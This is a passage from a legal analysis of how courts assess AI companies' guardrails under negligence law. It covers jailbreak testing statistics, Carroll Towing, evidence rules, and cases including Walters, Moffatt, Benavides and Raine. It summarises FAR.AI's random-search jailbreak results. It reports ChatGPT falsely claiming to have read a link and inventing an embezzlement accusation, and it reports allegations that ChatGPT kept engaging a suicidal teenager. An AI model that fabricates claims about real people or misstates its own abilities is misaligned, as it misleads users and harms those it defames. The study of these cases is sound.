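| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

One miss in the 3,000 tests would have raised the upper limit on the miss rate only to about 0.16%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million tests without a miss.

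Independence is hard to achieve. Test writers often take a few requests and reword each one many times. If the 3,000 inputs are 30 requests in 100 wordings each, and the filter reliably recognises those 30 subjects, most of the rewordings add little information. A standard approximation for the effective number of tests is

n / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of wordings per request and r is the correlation between results for the same request. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 inputs are worth about 275, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If all the wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, there are really 30 tests and the limit is 9.5%. A test with no misses gives no way to estimate the correlation, so the company has to assume one or learn it from other tests.

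Grading errors can also hide misses. If the grader overlooked 23.6% of real failures, as FAR.AI's did, the 0.1% limit would rise to 0.13%. If a company runs twenty such tests on a filter whose true miss rate is 0.1%, it can expect about one to show no misses by chance. A reader who sees only that test will overestimate how well the filter works.

The limit also applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random variants and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports an estimate that fewer than about 0.3% of variants drawn the same way would work. There are more than 100 million possible variants, so roughly 300,000 could still work. An attacker who learns from each refusal isn't drawing at random, so passing random tests, however many, doesn't put an upper limit on that attacker's chance of success.

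## How does a court decide whether precautions were reasonable?

Every guardrail misses something, so a miss doesn't by itself prove negligence. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonably careful company would have done more or acted differently.

### The Carroll Towing formula

The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 the barge Anna C was lying at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug secured its mooring lines badly, and it drifted with five other barges into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the Anna C's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody knew about the leak and the barge sank.

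The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the attendant's absence. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. The court held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour where crews were constantly moving barges, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

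Suppose a chatbot company faces a 5% chance each year of causing a $10 million harm, and a guardrail costing $200,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The guardrail would prevent an expected $400,000 of harm a year (4% × $10 million). That is twice its cost, so reasonable care requires it. A second guardrail at the same price would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent only $50,000 of expected harm a year, so the company can reasonably leave it out.

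A court has to compare the cost of each precaution with the extra harm it prevents. Together the two guardrails cost $400,000 and prevent $450,000 of harm, so a plaintiff could make the second one look worthwhile by presenting them as a package. The result also depends on which guardrails the company already has. If the second guardrail halves whatever risk remains, a company with no other guardrail could use it to cut the chance from 5% to 2.5%, preventing $250,000 of harm for $200,000.

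The burden includes the help that legitimate users lose as well as the price of the software. If the first guardrail also blocks 50,000 legitimate requests a year, and each costs the user $5, the total burden rises to $450,000 and the guardrail fails the test. Ramakrishnan defends negligence over strict liability partly for this reason. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay whenever someone misused an answer about safe doses of a medicine, so it would make its model refuse too many of those questions. Under negligence, it would have to pay only for unjustified answers, so it would have less reason to refuse people who need the information.

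When the possible harm is very large, the formula can require expensive precautions against small risks. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes.

| Regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost over the previous regime | Extra expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
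| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step passes the test easily. But the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so even a guarantee of winning every lawsuit would be worth at most 2% of that, or $100 million. On these figures, avoiding liability could justify the cost of the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, although Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both.

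### Where the probabilities come from

A company can usually work out what a guardrail costs, but the probability of harm is much harder to establish because nobody can read it from an opaque model's weights. The company has to estimate it from tests and past incidents, and a miss rate is only one part of that estimate.

Suppose 1,000 dangerous conversations a year reach the chatbot, the filter misses 5% of them, and one miss in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. The 50 misses produce about a 5% chance of an injury each year, as in the example above. A guardrail that reduces the misses to 10 cuts that chance to about 1% and is worth buying. But if only one miss in 10,000 leads to an injury, the same guardrail prevents $40,000 of expected harm and isn't worth $200,000. The answer depends on how often a bad reply leads to an injury, which a test of the filter doesn't measure. The other inputs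 change whenever the company updates its model or attackers find a new method.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge a developer's care without explaining what happened inside the model. In cases about car design, they consider the manufacturer's policies, its deliberate decisions about what to release, and overall death rates. In cases about badly supervised employees, they consider accident rates and training, without requiring anyone to explain the neuroscience behind a mistake. This approach lets a plaintiff prove carelessness without showing how the model's weights produced an answer, but it doesn't supply the missing probability.

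Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, which would make guardrails central to the question of breach. Courts don't have to adopt the proposal, and a list of the guardrails a company used doesn't by itself show what a better one would have cost.

Sometimes no available guardrail would have prevented the harm. Weil argues that negligence law can't impose liability in such cases, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have decided not to release the model. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts are reluctant to find people negligent for choosing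 to do an ordinary activity. Few judges would let a jury find a lorry driver negligent just for taking a longer, prettier route, even though the extra miles put pedestrians at risk. Ramakrishnan doesn't expect judges to treat the release of a dangerous AI system as leniently, and found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

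### What other companies do

Jurors who can't calculate a probability can still compare a company with its competitors. The leading case on industry custom was decided in 1932, and Whitney reproduces the main passages of the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, as four other tows did. But the tugs' owner hadn't supplied radio receivers, and the crews' own sets weren't working.

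Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner was following the usual practice. The court still held the tugs liable, because a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that the courts have the final say on what care requires.

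A chatbot company that lacks a filter most of its competitors use will therefore struggle to justify the omission. Having the same filter as everyone else is good evidence of care but not a complete defence. One company's new guardrail can also count against competitors that don't adopt it, once it is cheap and works well. A plaintiff would struggle to show that a competitor was careless for not copying the early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The plaintiff would have a much better argument with the latest version, which is much cheaper to run and rarely refuses ordinary requests.

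AI companies may have no settled custom for a court to consider. The UK AI Security Institute found large differences between companies' safeguards, and many companies keep their thresholds secret. If a settled custom exists, a court may give it more weight than the Second Circuit did in The T.J. Hooper. In Carroll Towing, the same court left open whether custom could excuse a barge attendant's absence at night.

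### Standards, statutes and the company's own rules

A court can compare a company's precautions with a voluntary standard, such as NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It can treat following the standard as evidence of care and ignoring it as evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company could carry out all four functions and still choose a filter that misses half of the harmful messages. Its records would show that it had considered the risk, but not that its choice was reasonable.

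A safety statute usually sets a minimum. In many states, violating a statute counts as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. Complying with one is evidence of care, but the jury can still decide that the circumstances required more. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against catastrophic risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. A developer could comply fully with both laws and still have a chatbot that responds badly to suicidal teenagers, because those duties concern other dangers. Some statutes go further and give listed safeguards a fixed legal effect.

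A company's internal rules can help either side. Suppose the online pharmacy's manual requires staff to review every self-harm flag within an hour, and they once take three hours. The plaintiff can use the manual as evidence that the company knew about the danger and thought a one-hour review was feasible. But the delay wasn't necessarily negligent, because the pharmacy may have set itself a stricter rule than the law requires. If every internal target became a legal duty, companies would have a reason to write weaker manuals. For the same reason, a company can't defend itself just by showing that it followed its own manual if the manual was too lax.

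Evidence of a routine can also help a company prove that a guardrail was running. Federal Rule of Evidence 406 allows evidence of an organisation's routine practice to prove that it acted the same way on a particular occasion (U.S. Code, 2023). If the pharmacy has lost the log of a conversation, it could offer evidence that its software sent every message through the filter. According to the drafters' notes printed with the rule, the key factors in deciding whether something counts as a routine are adequate sampling and uniform behaviour. A plaintiff would therefore ask which route the message took, since a filter can run on one route and be off on another, as happened with Anthropic's filter. Evidence of a routine can prove only that the filter ran, and the jury still has to decide whether the filter was good enough.

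### Expert witnesses

Most jurors need an expert to explain thresholds and miss rates. Under Rule 702, which governs experts in federal court, the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts used to let the jury weigh any doubts about whether testimony met these requirements. Since 2023, the text of the rule has required the party calling the expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

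An expert who says that a filter catches 95% of harmful messages may therefore have to show that the test messages resembled the conversation in the case. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, did far better on public prompts than on Young's new ones. An expert could report the public score accurately and still apply it badly to a teenager's messages that looked nothing like those prompts.

A guardrail's scores can also become evidence. Suppose a plaintiff offers a classifier's self-harm score of 0.92 to prove that a message showed real danger. If an expert relies on the score, Rule 702 applies. According to Furman, the rule doesn't clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert, for example when the witness only operated the software. Whether it applies matters less if the plaintiff offers the score only to show what the company's system recorded, because the system recorded the score whether or not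 it was right.

The committee that Furman chairs proposed a new Rule 707 to fill this gap, and published it for comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggests that a party could prove an AI system's output is reliable, even if nobody can explain it, by showing how developers trained the system and using evidence such as validation studies to establish a low error rate. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert as well. The committee didn't recommend adopting that draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest date for any version more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

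Experts are expensive. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would let some plaintiffs reach a jury without one.

### A safer alternative design

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff often has to identify the design the company should have used instead. The most influential statement of this rule is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the law that courts may follow or reject. Under that section, as quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective if "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe".

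Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the section, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* against critics who thought it asked too much of plaintiffs. They argue that it reflects the majority position in American case law and that consumers' expectations can't serve as a workable test by themselves. The requirement is less strict than it may sound. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* notes that the alternative design need not have been on the market, provided an expert testifies that the company could reasonably have adopted it when it sold the product. A court may also waive the requirement for a product so dangerous and so useless that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use it.

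This rule is easier to apply to guardrails than to models. A plaintiff can't say which of a model's billions of weights should have been different, but can name a filter, run it on the conversation in question and find out the filter's cost. The company can answer that the filter would also have blocked thousands of harmless conversations. Under California's jury instruction, jurors must consider the alternative's disadvantages as well as its cost, so the parties argue about much the same trade-off as under Carroll Towing.

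The rule works less well when the complaint is that the company tested too little before release. Ramakrishnan argues that because nobody designs a model's weights, asking jurors about an "alternative design" may confuse them when the issue is how much testing was enough. The plaintiff also needs to know which versions of a hosted chatbot and its filters were running on the day of the harm. This is harder to establish than for a car or a ladder, because the company may change the chatbot and filters many times a year.

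### Guardrails added after the harm

After an accident, a company may add the guardrail that the plaintiff says was missing. If that guardrail would have made the harm less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the plaintiff from using its addition to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code give two reasons for the rule. The first is that a repair is consistent with a pure accident. As a judge remarked in 1869, the world's getting "wiser as it gets older" doesn't prove that "it was foolish before". The second, which the notes give more weight, is that the law shouldn't discourage people from making things safer. According to the notes, the rule covers repairs, new safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees.

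The court may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as challenging a witness's credibility. It may also admit the evidence to prove who controlled something or whether a precaution was feasible, if the other side disputes those points. In a 1961 case cited in the notes, an aircraft manufacturer had redesigned a part after a crash, and the court allowed evidence of the new design to show that a safer one had been feasible.

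OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat to another, date from May 2026. In a federal suit over a death in 2025, the plaintiff couldn't use them to prove that OpenAI was negligent. But if OpenAI argued that nothing similar was feasible in 2025, the judge could admit them on that point. OpenAI could probably keep them out of evidence by conceding that they were feasible and arguing that a careful company wouldn't have built them yet.

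The rule covers only measures taken after the harm in the case. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one death in March and another in June, and the company installs a new filter in April. In a suit over the March death, the rule bars the plaintiff from using the filter to prove negligence. The rule doesn't apply in a suit over the June death, so the plaintiff could use the filter to show that the company knew of the danger by April. The commentary that the Minnesota Legislature publishes on the state's rule takes the same approach to design changes made after a customer bought a product but before the accident.

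McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, criticises Rule 407 for not defining which measures it covers, which has led courts to different results. This is a problem for AI companies because they constantly change their models and filters. A court may have to decide whether the rule covers a routine update that happened to fix the problem, or whether it covers an internal report on the incident as well as the repair that followed.

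State courts use their own rules of evidence. Under Texas Rule of Evidence 407, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove that defect. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's ban on evidence of precautions taken after an injury doesn't apply to strict product liability claims. So in the many chatbot suits in California's courts, a guardrail added after the injury may be admissible on a product claim even if the plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence in the same trial.

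### Misuse that the company could foresee

Foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself excuse a company, even if the user broke its terms of service or tricked the guardrail, because reasonable care includes precautions against what other people are likely to do. In Carroll Towing, the men from the tug had secured the lines badly, but the barge's owner still bore part of the loss. The court thought the owner should have expected some careless work in such a busy harbour. The opinion also mentions an earlier case in which boys maliciously untied an unattended boat, which then hit another vessel, and the court didn't blame the owner for having no watchman.

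Ramakrishnan would limit the liability of developers for misuse of general-purpose models in many cases, but calls it indefensible to say they should never be liable, as some people in the AI industry believe. Someone who learns programming from a model may use that skill to steal cryptocurrency, and it seems wrong to hold the developer liable just for providing good lessons. Similarly, courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences, even though it is foreseeable that some buyers will drive badly. Judges could end many misuse claims early with similar rulings.

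Ramakrishnan thinks a claim is stronger when a chatbot gives dangerous information to a suicidal user and the developer hasn't installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. The user's purpose was foreseeable, and a feasible precaution existed. Ramakrishnan thinks no court would hold the developer strictly liable if a lawyer truthfully told the chatbot that the questions were for research on AI liability, then later used the answers for suicide. A negligence claim would depend on what the developer could reasonably have noticed.

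Test results help show which evasions a company should have expected. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 very cheaply, so Grok's developer could hardly call such evasion unforeseeable. A company whose safeguards resist experts for seven hours has a better argument that it did enough. The strength of that argument depends on what the safeguards are meant to prevent, since seven hours of expert work is a small obstacle to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

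## When has evidence of safeguards decided a case?

Few lawsuits over AI systems have produced a judgment on whether the company took reasonable care. Some companies settle first, as Character Technologies did in Garcia, and many suits are still pending. The best-known ruling in a developer's favour is Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case from Georgia.

### The false accusation in Walters

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the foundation's board, pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then opened a new chat and supplied only a link to the complaint.

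OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the second chat. ChatGPT first replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. Riehl sent the link again with no other text, and ChatGPT apologised and summarised a nonexistent lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When Riehl asked again whether it could read the link, ChatGPT answered "yes" and identified the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT made one up.

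Walters had never been the treasurer and had nothing to do with the case. Riehl had been a friend of Walters for years and had a copy of the real complaint. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The next day both men entered the same prompts again, but ChatGPT didn't repeat the error. Walters sued OpenAI a month later.

### Why OpenAI won

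Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, so the case never reached a jury. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets out three separate grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover because he had admitted under oath that the output did him no harm.

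OpenAI's safeguards mattered most to the second ground. In a Georgia defamation case, a publisher is negligent if it uses less skill and care than a reasonable publisher in its position would. OpenAI's expert witness, Jules White, said the company had gone to great lengths to reduce false output. It had trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then adjusted them using human feedback. OpenAI also showed that it had warned Riehl about errors when he signed up, in its terms of use, and directly below the box where he typed his prompts.

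Walters offered no expert evidence in reply. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, his lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's answer that, under this argument, a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without facing strict liability, meaning liability for every mistake however careful it had been.

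As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. He offered the warnings as evidence of this. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that a company that keeps telling users its statements are unreliable must know that it is circulating false information. Cason disagreed, and treated the warnings and the efforts to reduce errors as evidence against malice.

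### How far the ruling reaches

Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* attributes to the court a sentence that begins "OpenAI exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT". AI companies will want to cite it, but Cason may have been restating the expert's opinion. Goldman quotes narrower reasoning, that Walters had "identified no evidence" of the procedures a reasonable publisher would have used, or that OpenAI had failed to use them. In Georgia, a defendant can win summary judgment by pointing to a gap like this in the plaintiff's evidence. If Walters had called an expert who named a better precaution and explained why a careful company would have adopted it, the question might have gone to a jury.

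OpenAI would have won even without the ruling on negligence. Cason wrote that the lack of defamatory meaning was enough by itself, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no damage. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance on when developers are liable for false output. The ruling also comes from a state trial court, whose rulings don't bind other courts.

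Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the market leader, more or less sets the industry standard that the court used to judge it. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff could cite The T.J. Hooper and reply that the whole industry had lagged. That reply is harder to make in a Georgia defamation case because, according to a Georgia decision that OpenAI cited, the profession itself sets the standard "to a substantial degree".

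The evidence was mostly about training and warnings, so the ruling offers little guidance on filters. White reported that monitoring the accuracy of ChatGPT's output in real time was not technically feasible. This is plausible as a general claim, because a filter would need accurate information about every person a user might mention. But a simpler check might have helped Riehl. His version of ChatGPT couldn't open links, and a pattern match could have found the link in his messages and added a notice that ChatGPT had not read the document. The notice would have cost almost nothing and wouldn't have required checking any claims about Walters. A plaintiff with an expert could have argued that a careful company would have added it, although Riehl's scepticism would have made it hard to show that the omission caused any harm.

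The warnings may also count for less with readers who have less experience of ChatGPT than Riehl, who had used it for months and had seen it produce what he called "flat-out fictional" responses. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects people to rely more on AI output as it improves, even with disclaimers. A court would then find it harder to hold that a reasonable user wouldn't have believed the output.

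### An airline that offered almost no evidence of care

Air Canada lost a case over its chatbot in February 2024 at a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the rule that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the discount. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

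The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. A company must take reasonable care that the information it gives customers is accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

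Air Canada's nearest thing to evidence of care was the page on its website that had the correct information. Rivers wrote that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The decision mentions no testing, no staff review of the chatbot's answers and no filter. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't supply a copy. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

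The decision in *Moffatt* doesn't establish that a language model invented the chatbot's answer, although commentators often cite it as such a case. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. Moffatt used the chatbot on 11 November 2022, almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have displayed an outdated or badly worded answer that an employee had written.

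The Moffatt decision has little weight as a precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. He also didn't say what precautions would have been enough. Moffatt formally had to prove negligence, but Rivers inferred it from a wrong answer that the airline couldn't adequately explain. Walters lost with similar evidence, since he too had a wrong answer but nothing to show what a careful company would have done.

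The two errors were very different, which may partly explain this. Air Canada wrote its own refund rules and could have checked the chatbot's answer against its webpage, or had the chatbot show the text of that page in reply to questions about refunds. OpenAI had no comparable source for everything users might ask about. Moffatt had also reasonably believed the answer and spent money because of it, whereas Riehl quickly found that his was false.

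### The limits missing from Tesla's Autopilot

In Benavides v. Tesla, a case about a car, the parties argued over the kind of written limit that a rule-based guardrail enforces. The case is also unusual because it reached a jury. Tesla's crash cases often end in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the plaintiff in that trial was a driver who had been drinking. The victims in Benavides were bystanders, who had never agreed to Tesla's terms or seen its warnings.

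On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have had three further limits. The first was a geofence, a rule that stops a system from running outside approved places. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes the owner's manual, which warned that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla's software still let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like this one. The software must have been able to tell the two kinds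 of road apart, because it already limited cruise control to 45 miles per hour away from highways. McGee had overridden that limit by pressing the accelerator.

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't respond. It says that the federal regulator for car safety eventually rejected the recommendation.

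The plaintiffs also wanted a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla's system checked for hands on the wheel instead, and an inattentive driver could receive a "strikeout". McGee had 23 of these in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's records showed repeated misuse by one identifiable driver, which is much stronger evidence of a known danger than a single flag from a filter that mostly raises false alarms. Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

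The last of the three limits was automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not sound a warning about them or brake. This was the plaintiffs' weakest point. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could have braked for an object off the road, and one of the plaintiffs' own experts acknowledged never having concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. Such braking would also produce false alarms. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the Chamber argues that a car that stops for a hazard that isn't there may be hit from behind.

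In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims but let a jury decide whether Autopilot was defectively designed and whether Tesla failed to give adequate warnings. These are product liability claims, so the jury didn't rule on negligence. The evidence was still similar to what a negligence case would need, because one of Florida's tests for a defective design depends on whether there was a reasonable alternative design.

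The two sides disagreed about what other carmakers were doing. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, told the jury that other companies were already using geofences, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Tesla says in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable car from 2019 with all the features they wanted. Both statements could be true, since a company could have used a geofence without the other two limits.

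Tesla also had a serious argument about causation. McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking, that he would have had a clear view of the junction if he had, and that he knew he was responsible for driving safely. Cummings conceded that McGee's phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot. But McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, which gave the jury a reason to connect his inattention to Autopilot.

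In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's $243 million total covers the design and warning claims together, so it doesn't show what the jury thought of the geofence alone.

The jury also heard evidence that had little to do with the three limits. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers used its handling of the crash data, and statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, to turn jurors against it. Jurors who suspect a company of hiding its records are unlikely to trust its claims about its safeguards. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did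 not exist.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026 before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states have asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would reduce them from $200 million to roughly $130 million. Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that Florida law allows no punitive damages on this evidence.

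The Chamber of Commerce objects that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more, and that this will discourage companies from adding any. The objection is fair for the claim about braking, since any car could benefit from brakes that detect more hazards. It is less convincing for the geofence and the camera, because those were limits on Autopilot itself, and a car without Autopilot wouldn't have needed them.

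### Output filters in two copyright cases

Filters on a model's output figured in two copyright rulings in 2025. Neither was a negligence case, and copying a protected work can be unlawful no matter how careful the copier was.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop infringing text from reaching them, and the authors didn't claim that any had. Judge William Alsup held in June that the training was fair use, and said the case would have been different if users had received infringing copies. The filter helped keep Claude's answers out of the dispute, but it was no defence to the claim that Anthropic had built a library from pirated books, a claim the company later settled for $1.5 billion.

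Getty Images v. Stability AI, which the High Court in London decided in November, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its copyright claim over the system's output before judgment. By then, Stability had blocked the prompts Getty had used to produce the disputed images, so Getty had much of what a court could have ordered. Getty still won a limited trade mark claim because early versions of the system had reproduced its watermarks.

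### What separated the winners from the losers

It helped the plaintiffs suing Air Canada and Tesla that each could point to a particular failure that a tribunal or jurors could understand without knowing how the system worked. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's own webpage, and Tesla's software let drivers do what its manual told them not to do. Walters had only the general complaint that OpenAI had released a product that makes mistakes. The amount of safety work a company had done doesn't explain these results, since Tesla could show far more of it than Air Canada and still had to pay far more.

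Warnings helped OpenAI because the only person who read the false statement had also seen the warnings and didn't believe the statement. Tesla's warnings did not protect two people standing beside a road. Its manual even helped the plaintiffs, because it showed that Tesla knew where the steering feature was unsuitable and relied on drivers not to use it there.

OpenAI also benefited from a plaintiff who called no expert and claimed no loss. In Benavides, the jury heard evidence from two experts for the plaintiffs, and the case involved a death and a serious injury. With so few cases, under different laws, it is impossible to tell how much each of these differences mattered. No company in the three cases presented a content filter's miss rate or threshold and had the court decide whether it was good enough.

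## How are guardrails used against the companies that built them?

Plaintiffs in many pending suits use an AI company's own guardrails as evidence against it. They argue that a flag shows the company knew of a danger, that a filter against one harm shows a filter against another was feasible, that a loosened rule shows a deliberate choice, or that a public promise of safety was false. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and the plaintiff usually writes it before seeing the company's internal records, so its figures are not established facts.

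### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for negligence and defective design, among other claims. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and picture in his conversations with ChatGPT and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

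A company that has noticed a particular person in danger can't rely on the low average risk across all its users. In the Carroll Towing formula, the probability of harm is much higher for that person, and having an employee read the conversation costs little.

The text of Raine's messages is better evidence than the number of flags. By April, according to the complaint, he was sending more than 300 messages a day, or over 2,100 a week. At that volume, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would produce about 21 false alarms a week, roughly the number his parents count. But the complaint quotes several messages in which he told ChatGPT plainly that he intended to die, and an employee who read them could hardly have taken them for false alarms.

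It is also unclear whether OpenAI had these scores at the time. Raine's parents say the software produced them as he wrote, but they don't explain how their lawyers obtained them. OpenAI offers a moderation classifier to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the messages through it after Raine's death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's software could detect, but the company's own logs would be needed to establish what it detected at the time. Negligence also covers dangers a company should have known about, so his parents may not need to prove that any employee saw a flag.

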